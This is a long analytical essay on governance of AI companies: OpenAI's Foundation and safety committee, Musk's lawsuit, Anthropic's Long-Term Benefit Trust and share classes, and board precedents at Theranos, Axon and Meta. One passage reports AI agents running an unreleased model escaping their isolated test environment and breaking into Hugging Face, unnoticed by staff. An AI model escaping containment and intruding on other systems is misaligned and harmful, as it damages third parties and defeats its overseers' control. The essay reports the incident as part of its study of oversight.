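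Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the new structure much better than the original plan but worse than the structure it replaced. The old charity had managed the whole business, while the Foundation has the decisive say only over safety and the choice of directors. The Foundation also lost the charity's special right to govern AGI. The coalition worried about a warrant that will give the Foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, because this rewards a charity for speed when it may need to be cautious.

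The overlap between the boards is a more immediate problem. The Foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but the nine people who do most of the supervising also sit on the company's board. They must attend yearly training on their separate duties. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was too strong, since the charity's board had dismissed the chief executive two years earlier, although the directors at that time did not also represent a company worth $500 billion.

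### Musk's lawsuit and who can enforce the mission

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024 and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He had given the charity $38 million and argued that its leaders had turned it into a business for their own profit. He wanted Altman removed, the restructuring undone and up to $150 billion paid to the charity. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself as long as he controlled it.

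The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict the same day (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

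The verdict therefore settled when Musk should have sued but not whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. The evidence about the mission was mixed. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his journal that OpenAI could not honestly claim to be committed to a nonprofit if it became a benefit corporation soon afterwards. He testified that his own stake was worth about $30 billion. But Musk had proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, which weakened his credibility as a witness for keeping it a charity.

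A three-year time limit makes it hard to sue over a charity's gradual departure from its mission. OpenAI created its subsidiary in 2019, took more money from Microsoft in later years and restructured in 2025, announcing each step publicly. A plaintiff has little harm to show after the first step but may miss the deadline by waiting until the harm is obvious. The court did not decide whether a donor can bring this kind of case. Ordinarily only the state can enforce a charity's purpose, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had declined to join Musk's suit.

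Only two state officials are left to act for all of humanity. They have done more than Musk did. Their objections kept the Foundation in control, and their conditions gave it a safety committee that the company cannot abolish on its own. But both also have other interests to weigh. California's memorandum opens with the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings, and its first condition is that the company keep its headquarters in the state. Bonta listed that condition among his achievements in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

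Only voters in California and Delaware have an indirect vote on who enforces OpenAI's duty to humanity, because they elect their states' attorneys general. They are a much smaller electorate than the one Altman described in 2016.

### Who made the safety decisions of 2026

Kolter testified at the trial that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said the company had not resisted. This is the strongest evidence any AI board has given that it can actually stop a release. It would be stronger still if the public knew which models were delayed and for how long, and if the company had disagreed with one of the delays.

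On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running an unreleased model had escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity in June but advised that stopping it "was not required", and the company did not realise its own models were responsible until Hugging Face reported the attack. The committee relies on executives for information, so it could hardly have stopped something they had not understood. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

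The committee supervised the investigation, but the known responses came from OpenAI itself. In August the company paused some training and testing of its next model, Astra, which it judged might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run on August 28 and released Astra in early September. The committee had the final say on that release, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), and Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. The committee presumably approved Astra, but OpenAI has not published the committee's reasons or any conditions it set.

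Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help with this work. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". His description fits the Foundation's budget better than its legal duties. But even its grantmaking was small at first. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025 and ended the year with interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

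On September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable.

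Christiano is nearly the opposite of the overseers Suleyman wanted for DeepMind. Few people outside AI had heard of him, but he can read a safety report and notice what is missing. His appointment also met California's deadline for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, about six weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card* dismissed it as a public relations move. It may have been partly that, but a company seeking only good publicity would probably not have chosen someone who had just written that it was not on track. He also advises the US government on AI, and the OpenAI Foundation said that in that role he would recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

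About a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The company accused them of a "breach of trust", a charge it defended in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied leaking to the press and said they had worked with outside experts as their jobs required. They addressed the letter to the safety committee, among others, and warned that colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns. Balesni had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with board members and executives, so at least some directors were involved in safety work between formal reviews.

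The dismissals are hard to judge without the company's evidence. But the committee needs people like these, because part-time directors learn about problems mainly from employees who are willing to describe them. The *Financial Times* had already reported that in July OpenAI broke up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

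Public evidence suggests that executives ran OpenAI's response in the autumn of 2026, though the committee had the authority to overrule them. Altman himself promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. There is no public record of the committee ordering a pause, rejecting a model or intervening in the dismissals in October or November. It may have done a great deal in private, as Kolter's testimony suggests it had before.

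### The share listing

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly told staff that the listing would come in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). By December OpenAI reportedly expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in a larger offer (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

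A listing need not end the Foundation's control. Public investors often buy shares in companies whose founders keep special voting rights, and the Class N shares could work in the same way. It is more of a concern that shareholders can remove a director with two-thirds of the votes, though they may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, shareholders other than the Foundation held 74 per cent of the company. If each share carried one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have required about nine-tenths of their votes, including Microsoft's.

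Only the Foundation could then choose the replacements, so investors could not install their own directors. They could still remove a director who had delayed a profitable model, as a warning to the others. They could not remove Kolter or Christiano this way, because neither sits on the company's board.

A listing might also answer some questions about the safety committee, because US companies must normally file their charters and important contracts when they sell shares to the public. Neither the agreement that gives the committee its right of approval nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out its powers has ever been published. Investors would have good reason to ask for both, since the committee can stop the company from selling its most valuable product.

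## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021 without putting a charity in charge of it. A small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic chooses four of its seven directors, using a special share that nobody else can hold. Anthropic has no parent company that could dismiss those directors, a position DeepMind's founders spent years trying to reach. But it depends on investors and cloud suppliers for its money and computing power. Since it listed on the stock market in November 2026, its founders have held just over half the votes on most other matters.

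### A share that elects directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may give up some profit for the public's sake. The company did not think this was enough. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) points out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Directors can therefore lose their seats for angering investors but face no similar penalty for endangering everyone else.

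Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a stockholder with no financial interest in the share price. It wrote an early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for a funding round in 2021. In 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The stock pays nothing and has no vote on ordinary stockholder business, but the trustees can use it to elect and remove certain directors.

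The number of directors the Trust could elect grew in stages that depended on dates and on how much money Anthropic had raised. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the Trust, describes the same gradual increase. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. It chose a gradual increase because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested design and believed that young companies work better with fewer people to consult.

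By early October 2026, the Trust had the right to fill a majority of the seats on Anthropic's board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user loops (2026) reviewed the charter then in force and counted seven seats, four of which the Trust could fill.

The trustees do not vote on whether to release a model. The directors they choose would have to persuade the rest of the board, if the question reached it. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen any explicit requirement for managers to leave such decisions to the board. A board can ordinarily overrule its chief executive on any subject, so the directors could insist on deciding, but they would need to hear about the release in time.

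The Trust has a right to advance notice of some major actions, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and selling a majority of the company's shares. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, the trustees can also block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The article may mean that they can block decisions through the directors they choose. If they have a separate veto, it is probably in an agreement that loops could not see.

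### What the trustees owe, and who can hold them to it

The Trust is a Delaware purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries. It shares Anthropic's aim of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances this aim with its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company affects.

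They therefore have no duty to put safety first. A trustee who supported a risky release because it would earn a lot of money could claim to have weighed everything properly. The purpose is also so vague that directors could defend almost any product under it. The same is true of the earlier wording in Anthropic's 2021 charter, "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026).

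The lawyers who designed the Trust wrote that it can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The public cannot enforce it. Two state attorneys general oversee OpenAI's Foundation, but at Anthropic the people most likely to sue a trustee are those who would lose money if the trustee were too cautious.

The Trust has five seats with one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors. Anthropic said they do this "in consultation with Anthropic" when it announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. The company can so argue for or against a candidate, but the trustees make the final choice. The trustees hold no equity, and Anthropic did not disclose any fees for them in its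 2023 announcement.

### The people on the Trust and the board

By late October 2026, only one of the first five trustees was left. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) give the membership at that time:

| Trustee | Background |
|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, formerly of the charity evaluator GiveWell |
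| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank |
| Ben Bernanke | Chair of the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, winner of the Nobel Prize in economics |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence |
| Vacant | Cuéllar held this seat until August 2026 |

Bernanke, who joined in July 2026, is the closest Anthropic has come to having an overseer as famous as Obama or Gore. According to Anthropic (2026), he said that how AI's potential plays out would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it". He knows how to run an institution that makes unpopular decisions under pressure from politicians and markets. He also has a vote in choosing the company's directors.

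Anthropic presented Fontaine's appointment as a response to the growing overlap between AI and national security. But none of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, a career AI safety researcher, was one of the first five trustees, but he left and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the current Trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems right about its membership. Stubbs could probably learn to question a technical report faster than most new trustees, but he would still need someone to tell him which report to request.

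Cuéllar's departure raises a different problem, because he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he went easy on the company as a trustee, but future trustees now know that they could get a senior job there. A rule against owning shares does little to protect their independence if they can become employees a few weeks later. A waiting period of a year or two would help. OpenAI has the same problem, since Fidji Simo went from its board to an executive job in 2025.

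The trustees have mostly chosen business leaders as directors:

| Director | Background | Elected by, before the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Co-founder and president | Common stockholders |
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Investors |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust |
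| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and a White House official in Trump's first term | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The Trust |
| Vacant | Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, resigned in May 2026 | The Trust |

Anthropic did not announce who had appointed Liddell, and loops worked it out by elimination. These directors know how to question a chief executive about money and strategy, and Narasimhan runs a company that cannot sell a drug until regulators are satisfied that it is safe. The empty seat gave the trustees an opportunity to appoint somebody who could judge a model's dangers without relying on Anthropic's staff.

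### One vote short of a majority

The empty seat could change the outcome of a board vote. Suppose the directors vote on postponing a profitable model, and everyone the Trust elected wants the delay while everyone else opposes it. On a full board, the delay wins by four votes to three. With one of the Trust's seats vacant, the vote ties at three to three. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei would therefore decide, and on these assumptions the model would be released.

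The seats and tie-breaking rule in this example are real, but the voting blocs are assumed. Directors often vote against the people who chose them, and Amodei might well favour a delay. But in October 2026 the directors chosen by the trustees could not have outvoted the others, even if they had all agreed. The trustees had left the seat empty for at least five months, and loops urged them to "really get on filling that vacant seat".

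Two of the Trust's own five seats were also vacant until Stubbs joined on October 21. Anthropic's 2023 announcement did not specify whether the trustees decide by majority. If they do, any two of the three remaining trustees could have chosen a majority of Anthropic's board.

### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic filed publicly for its listing on October 26, 2026 and began trading on November 19. Before that, it asked its shareholders to give the seven founders voting control over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The result was a company with five classes of common stock, of which only one was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, pointed out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*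 (2026) sets out who holds each class and what it can do:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

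The T, F and E shares have no economic value. The founders' 50.1 per cent is a fixed proportion of the vote, so they keep it even if they sell most of their ordinary stock. A majority of the founders decides how to use it, so four people are enough while all seven remain. If they cannot form a majority, their votes are split in the same proportion as those of the ordinary stockholders.

Investors lost more power in the listing than the Trust did. Since 2023, they had elected a director of their own, and Razavi held that seat. The founders can now decide the election of all three directors whom the Trust does not choose. This protects Anthropic from stock market pressure for short-term results, but it also lets the people running the company choose three of the seven directors who supervise them.

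Employees gained a say in one of the Trust's four board seats. According to 凤凰网, the director in that seat has "designated" status. When the trustees nominate that director, or remove one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a staff vote. The Trust has three other directors and the founders have three, so in a serious dispute employees could determine who casts the deciding vote. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The rule supports that conclusion for this one seat, but the committee has to object first, and its members may include directors whom the Trust elected.

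In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to change their company's board. Anthropic has given its staff a legal way to do something similar. This is an improvement if a ballot gives both sides time to explain themselves, which OpenAI's directors never did. But employees who own shares have a financial interest in the result, unlike the trustees, who are supposed to have none.

Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to take over after that. Investors therefore have to judge how the current founders will behave, and also how the successors to today's trustees, who serve one-year terms, will behave in ten or twenty years.

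Outside stockholders gained one right that could help the public. Stockholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue directors for failing to balance profit against its purpose, but normally only if the plaintiffs together hold at least 2 per cent of its shares. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports an offer price of $83, at which $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares. A charity or a rich campaigner could afford that. Such a suit would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision.

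### How to change or end the Trust

Anthropic has always described the Trust as an experiment. In 2023 it expected to make most changes by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But it also included "failsafe" provisions that allow a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. These provisions are the "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter expect other companies to copy.

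Anthropic did not give the percentages in that announcement. If the failsafe needs 75 per cent of all votes, and the new votes from the founders' special share count towards it, the founders start with 50.1 per cent and need another 24.9 points, or about half of everyone else's votes. If it needs 85 per cent, they need about 70 per cent of the others' votes. Investors could not reach either threshold without the founders. On these assumptions, the founders' share protects the Trust from outside investors but makes it more dependent on the founders.

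The charter gives the trustees more protection than the 2023 announcement suggests. In it, loops found no clause that lets other stockholders override the Trust. One section lets the company convert the Trust's stock into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the Trust and of large majorities of several other classes of stock. If stockholders can override the Trust without its consent, that power must come from the separate trust agreement, which loops had not seen. The Trust is apparently also a party to the Voting Agreement, another unpublished contract, which might oblige it to appoint directors in certain ways.

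Both documents were still private in early October, though loops thought the listing might make them public. Stokel-Walker, writing after Anthropic had filed its prospectus, says the structure would be very difficult to change because several parties would have to agree. That safeguard would be weaker if the founders, the staff and the large investors all wanted the same change.

### Whether the Trust is powerless

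The best-known criticism, which predates the listing, is *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic has not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders dislike. Its narrow claim is that anyone who read the trust agreement might see at once that the Trust had no real power. It also mentions a broader worry that even a well-drafted agreement may fail against people with a great deal of money at stake.

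Anthropic has publicly defended the override by arguing that an untested structure needs a way to correct mistakes, since few people get one right on the first try. Requiring a very large majority is a reasonable compromise, because a Trust that nobody could change might do harm if its members became reckless or stopped paying attention. But this defence doesn't explain why the company kept the override's terms private. Publishing the percentages would have let outsiders calculate how many investors it would take to end the Trust.

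The criticism is weaker now than when the post appeared. The trustees have since gained the right to elect a majority of the board, and the charter has a clause that protects their stock. By October 2026 they could also have made more use of their powers, because a board seat had been vacant since May and nobody was known to be stopping them from filling it.

Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The founders have good reason to choose people who share their values, but those trustees may also share the founders' mistakes, such as overconfidence that Anthropic has to build a dangerous system before a less careful company does.

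### What the trustees are known to have done

The trustees have elected directors and chosen replacements for departing trustees. They also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks. Under the 2024 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the board was to approve changes in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trustees. This lets them address the public, but they depend on Anthropic to publish what they write.

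There is no well-documented case of the Trust changing a decision. Anthropic never expected it to intervene in everyday business. In the 2023 announcement, the company gave it longer-range work, such as ensuring that executives have an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. If nothing extreme has happened, the lack of visible intervention may be what the Trust's designers intended. But outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees are giving excellent private advice or managers are ignoring them.

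Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30, 2026, eleven days after the listing, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. In late October, Mowshowitz had read the company's filing to mean that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic had therefore either changed its position within about a month or been more willing to act alone than it had indicated in the filing.

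It is unclear whether the trustees pressed for these measures, approved them or merely heard about them. Even close involvement would be weak evidence of their power, because Amodei wanted the delay too. Anthropic's refusal earlier in 2026 to drop its limits on military use is weak evidence for the same reason. The Trust matters most when its members want to stop something Amodei wants to do, and no such dispute has become public.

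Anthropic postponed its next product just after selling shares to thousands of new investors, who did not have the votes to replace anyone. For now, much of the protection that DeepMind's founders wanted from a board comes from the votes of Anthropic's founders, and it will last only as long as they remain cautious.

### Suppliers without votes

Anthropic has to keep several companies willing to supply it, but none of them can dismiss its directors, whereas DeepMind's founders had to negotiate with a single owner that could refuse any request. Google, one of Anthropic's suppliers, bought about $10 billion of its shares at the listing, Zinner reports. Amazon has agreed to hold no more than 12 per cent of Anthropic, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic reserves its non-voting Class N stock mainly for business partners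 like these.

A supplier can influence a company without having a vote. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic's directors held back a profitable model for long enough, the company might miss such a target and lose funding it expected. This could happen even if Google did not oppose the delay or know the reason for it. A contract like this can discourage caution more reliably than a hostile director can, because a director might listen to the argument for delay.

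The chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it up to $42 billion for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. The loans carry 9 per cent interest, which is added to the debt instead of being due immediately. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, it would owe almost $3.8 billion in interest after one year, whether or not it had released anything.

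Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion. The listing raised about $117 billion more. Together these sums cover less than a third of the commitments, so Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing. It had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, but The Irish Times (2026), in *After Anthropic’s public debut*, predicts that it will burn billions of dollars in its first years as a listed company. Anthropic can afford a six-week pause, but a two-year pause might leave the trustees in control of a company that could not pay for its computers.

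*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicted this kind of pressure when it warned about staff and technology companies that want profit. Anthropic's employees have shares that would lose value in a long delay, and competitors would gladly hire them. But many joined because they worried about AI, so they could be stricter than the founders. They could show this through the Class E vote, but only if the nominating committee first objects to the Trust's choice.

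## Boards of prominent people at other companies: Theranos, Axon and Meta

No public dispute has yet shown whether Ben Bernanke and Anthropic's other trustees would oppose the company, but prominent people at other companies have faced that test. Former statesmen sat on the board of the blood-testing company Theranos while its founder deceived investors. Most members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned over the company's plan to arm drones. Meta, which owns Facebook, let a board that includes a former prime minister overrule its decisions on individual posts.

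### The statesmen of Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. In 2011 she met George Shultz, who had been Ronald Reagan's secretary of state. Their meeting was supposed to take ten minutes but lasted two and a half hours, according to Fortune (2014). Shultz was struck by her "purity of motivation" and joined the board that month. Over the next three years he introduced her to nearly all the other outside directors.

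By October 2015 Theranos had ten such directors, including Shultz, Henry Kissinger, former secretary of defence William Perry, two former senators, a retired admiral and a retired general, James Mattis. Only two had worked in medicine: William Foege, an epidemiologist, and Bill Frist, a former senator who had been a heart surgeon. Fortune (2015) called the group impressive but unsuitable for a $9 billion company, partly because none was then running another company.

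Mattis conceded at Holmes's trial in 2021 that he knew very little about science and had no background in laboratory testing. Theranos paid him $150,000 a year and gave him 500,000 stock options, according to KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial*. He had also invested $85,000 of his own money, CNN's *Former Defense Secretary James Mattis testifies in trial of Elizabeth Holmes* reported, so he probably believed in the product. He told the court he could not see why the board was "being surprised by such fundamental issues".

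In October 2015 *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that Theranos ran most of its tests on standard machines instead of its own device. Shultz and the admiral, Gary Roughead, later admitted under oath that they had not followed up on public allegations of this kind. When a lawyer asked one of them if he had looked into whether the technology was working, he replied, "It didn't occur to me," according to KFF Health News' *Former Theranos Directors Did Not Follow Up On Public Allegations*. Directors did not need scientific training to ask how many tests ran on the company's own device.

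Shultz's grandson Tyler had worked at Theranos and told him that its tests were unreliable, but Shultz sided with Holmes. Schuett and colleagues recommend having a trusted contact among the staff, but such a contact is of little use to a director who trusts the chief executive more.

Even a suspicious board would have struggled to act. Holmes owned about half the stock, and John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the company, writes in his book *Bad Blood* that each of her shares carried a hundred votes, which gave her about 99 per cent of the votes. She could have replaced any director who opposed her, although ten directors resigning together would have alarmed investors.

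The directors' names helped to bring in money, though how much is hard to measure. The clearest case is Daniel Mosley, a lawyer who heard about Theranos from his client Kissinger. Mosley invested almost $6 million and introduced Holmes to several very rich families, including the Waltons, who own much of Walmart. Rupert Murdoch and Larry Ellison also invested, according to Court TV's *Former US defense secretary testifies in Holmes fraud trial*. But some investors had another reason to be impressed, because Holmes had given them reports to which she had added drug companies' logos, as if those companies had approved the technology. In January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

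Most of Theranos's famous directors stayed with the company for more than a year after the scandal broke. Theranos renamed the group a "board of counselors" and disbanded it at the start of 2017, Business Insider reported.

A board overseeing AGI would have a harder technical job. Theranos's device did less than Holmes claimed, and a director could have checked by sending the same patient's blood to two laboratories. The directors of an AI company also have to worry about a system that can do more than its developers realise, which no simple comparison would reveal. But Theranos is an unfair precedent in another respect, because its directors held stock options and nobody had appointed them to protect the public. Trustees with no shares and an explicit duty to consider safety, as DeepMind's founders wanted, would have had more reason to ask awkward questions, though they would still have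 needed to know which questions to ask.

### Busy directors and political connections

Theranos is one notorious case, but economists have studied overcommitted directors at many companies. In *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, Fich and Shivdasani (2006) called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards were less profitable and had lower market-to-book ratios, which compare a company's stock market value with the value in its accounts.

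They also found that at these companies, chief executives' jobs depended less on performance. On this measure, boards that were independent but busy were no different from boards dominated by the company's own managers. This result is the most relevant to an AI company because it concerns a board's willingness to remove the chief executive. An outsider who sits on three other boards counts as independent but may supervise no better than an employee.

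Such a correlation could have another explanation, such as weak companies recruiting whoever will accept, so the paper also examined how share prices moved when directors' commitments changed. Prices rose by more than the market would explain when a busy outside director left. When a director became busy by taking an extra seat, the other companies where that person was a director lost value. Investors apparently thought directors' attention was limited. Studies of attendance also found that directors go to fewer meetings when a crisis at another company distracts them.

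Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Anahit Mkrtchyan found in 2013 that busy directors tended to help companies that had recently listed on the stock market, which need experience and contacts more than supervision. The founders of a young AI company might therefore benefit from a famous adviser, but they might be wrong to expect that person to supervise the company well.

Political careers are valuable to shareholders for a different reason, which seems to be access to the government. In a 2009 study of large American companies, Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So found that share prices rose when a company nominated a politically connected director. After the Republicans won the presidency in 2000, companies with Republican connections gained value and those with Democratic connections lost it. On that evidence, Google's shareholders would have seen little benefit in giving Obama a board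 seat in January 2017, when his party was about to leave the White House.

None of this research measured safety. A rise in the share price shows that investors expect more profit, but an AGI board's most important decisions might be to give up profit. The findings on directors' attention apply better to AGI boards than those on company value, because a director who misses meetings is no use to shareholders or the public.

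### Nine resignations at Axon

Axon's AI ethics board had the expertise that Theranos's directors lacked. Its twelve members were AI ethicists, law professors, and advocates of police reform and civil liberties. They could only advise, but Axon sometimes took their advice, as in 2019, when they recommended against putting facial recognition on its police body cameras.

Axon had been exploring a drone armed with a Taser since at least 2016. The board spent about a year examining a proposal to let some police forces try one, according to a Protocol article excerpted in flyingpenguin's *Ethics Shock*. The drone was meant for situations where it might save an officer from having to use a gun. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even this narrow pilot, according to a statement by the members quoted in AI News.

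Weeks later, gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo and twenty-one at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, after giving the board two days' notice, Axon announced a much larger plan to develop Taser drones, station them in schools and other likely targets, and surround those places with live-streaming cameras. Fortune (2022) reported that the drone could ram the attacker if the Taser failed.

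The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, which Axon's operating principles required. According to WIRED's *Axon's Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*, he also said Axon had never asked the board to review any use in schools.

Smith argued that the only current answer to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that a weapon that did not kill could be an improvement. He also said that the public should be able to discuss the idea, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). But he could have invited that discussion without announcing that Axon would build the product, and the board had already spent a year discussing a milder version.

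Nine of the twelve resigned on June 6. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had joined believing they could influence the company's direction. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so if the membership had not changed, at least one person who had been willing to test the drone also left. The way Axon treated its board, or the plan for schools, must have mattered too, along with the weapon itself.

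Axon said the same day that it was halting the project. *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) gives the company's account. The 8–4 vote had not stopped the project, but four days of publicity did. Resignation worked because it showed the public that the people who knew most about Axon's plans had stopped trusting the company, which a confidential vote could not do. It also meant that Axon could no longer benefit from the members' good reputations.

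Members can resign only once. After they leave, they no longer see the company's plans, and the company can replace them with more agreeable people. The threat of resignation may influence managers for longer than a resignation does, but only while managers believe it, and members who value their influence always have a reason to stay until the company does something worse. Members of Axon's ethics board had stayed after the company rejected their advice on earlier occasions. When the company bought a manufacturer of military drones in 2023, as The Markup reported, nine members had already resigned and could not do so again in protest.

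The halt also cost Axon little. The company had announced the drone but was not yet earning income from it, and Smith had said it might still be years away. An AI company that had already spent billions of dollars training a model would find it much harder to back down.

The public might also learn less from a resignation from an AGI board than from the ones at Axon. Axon had described its drones in a press release, so the members could explain exactly what they objected to. A trustee who had seen an unreleased model would probably have signed a confidentiality agreement and might be able to say only that something was wrong. It would help to give trustees advance permission to explain a resignation, similar to the freedom to speak that the DeepMind Health reviewers had.

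### A court for Facebook posts

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in April 2018 that his company might need something "almost like a Supreme Court". The Cambridge Analytica scandal had just broken, and he was about to face hostile questions in Congress. Meta's Oversight Board took its first cases in October 2020. It hears appeals from users whose posts Meta has removed and from people who think Meta should have removed someone else's post.

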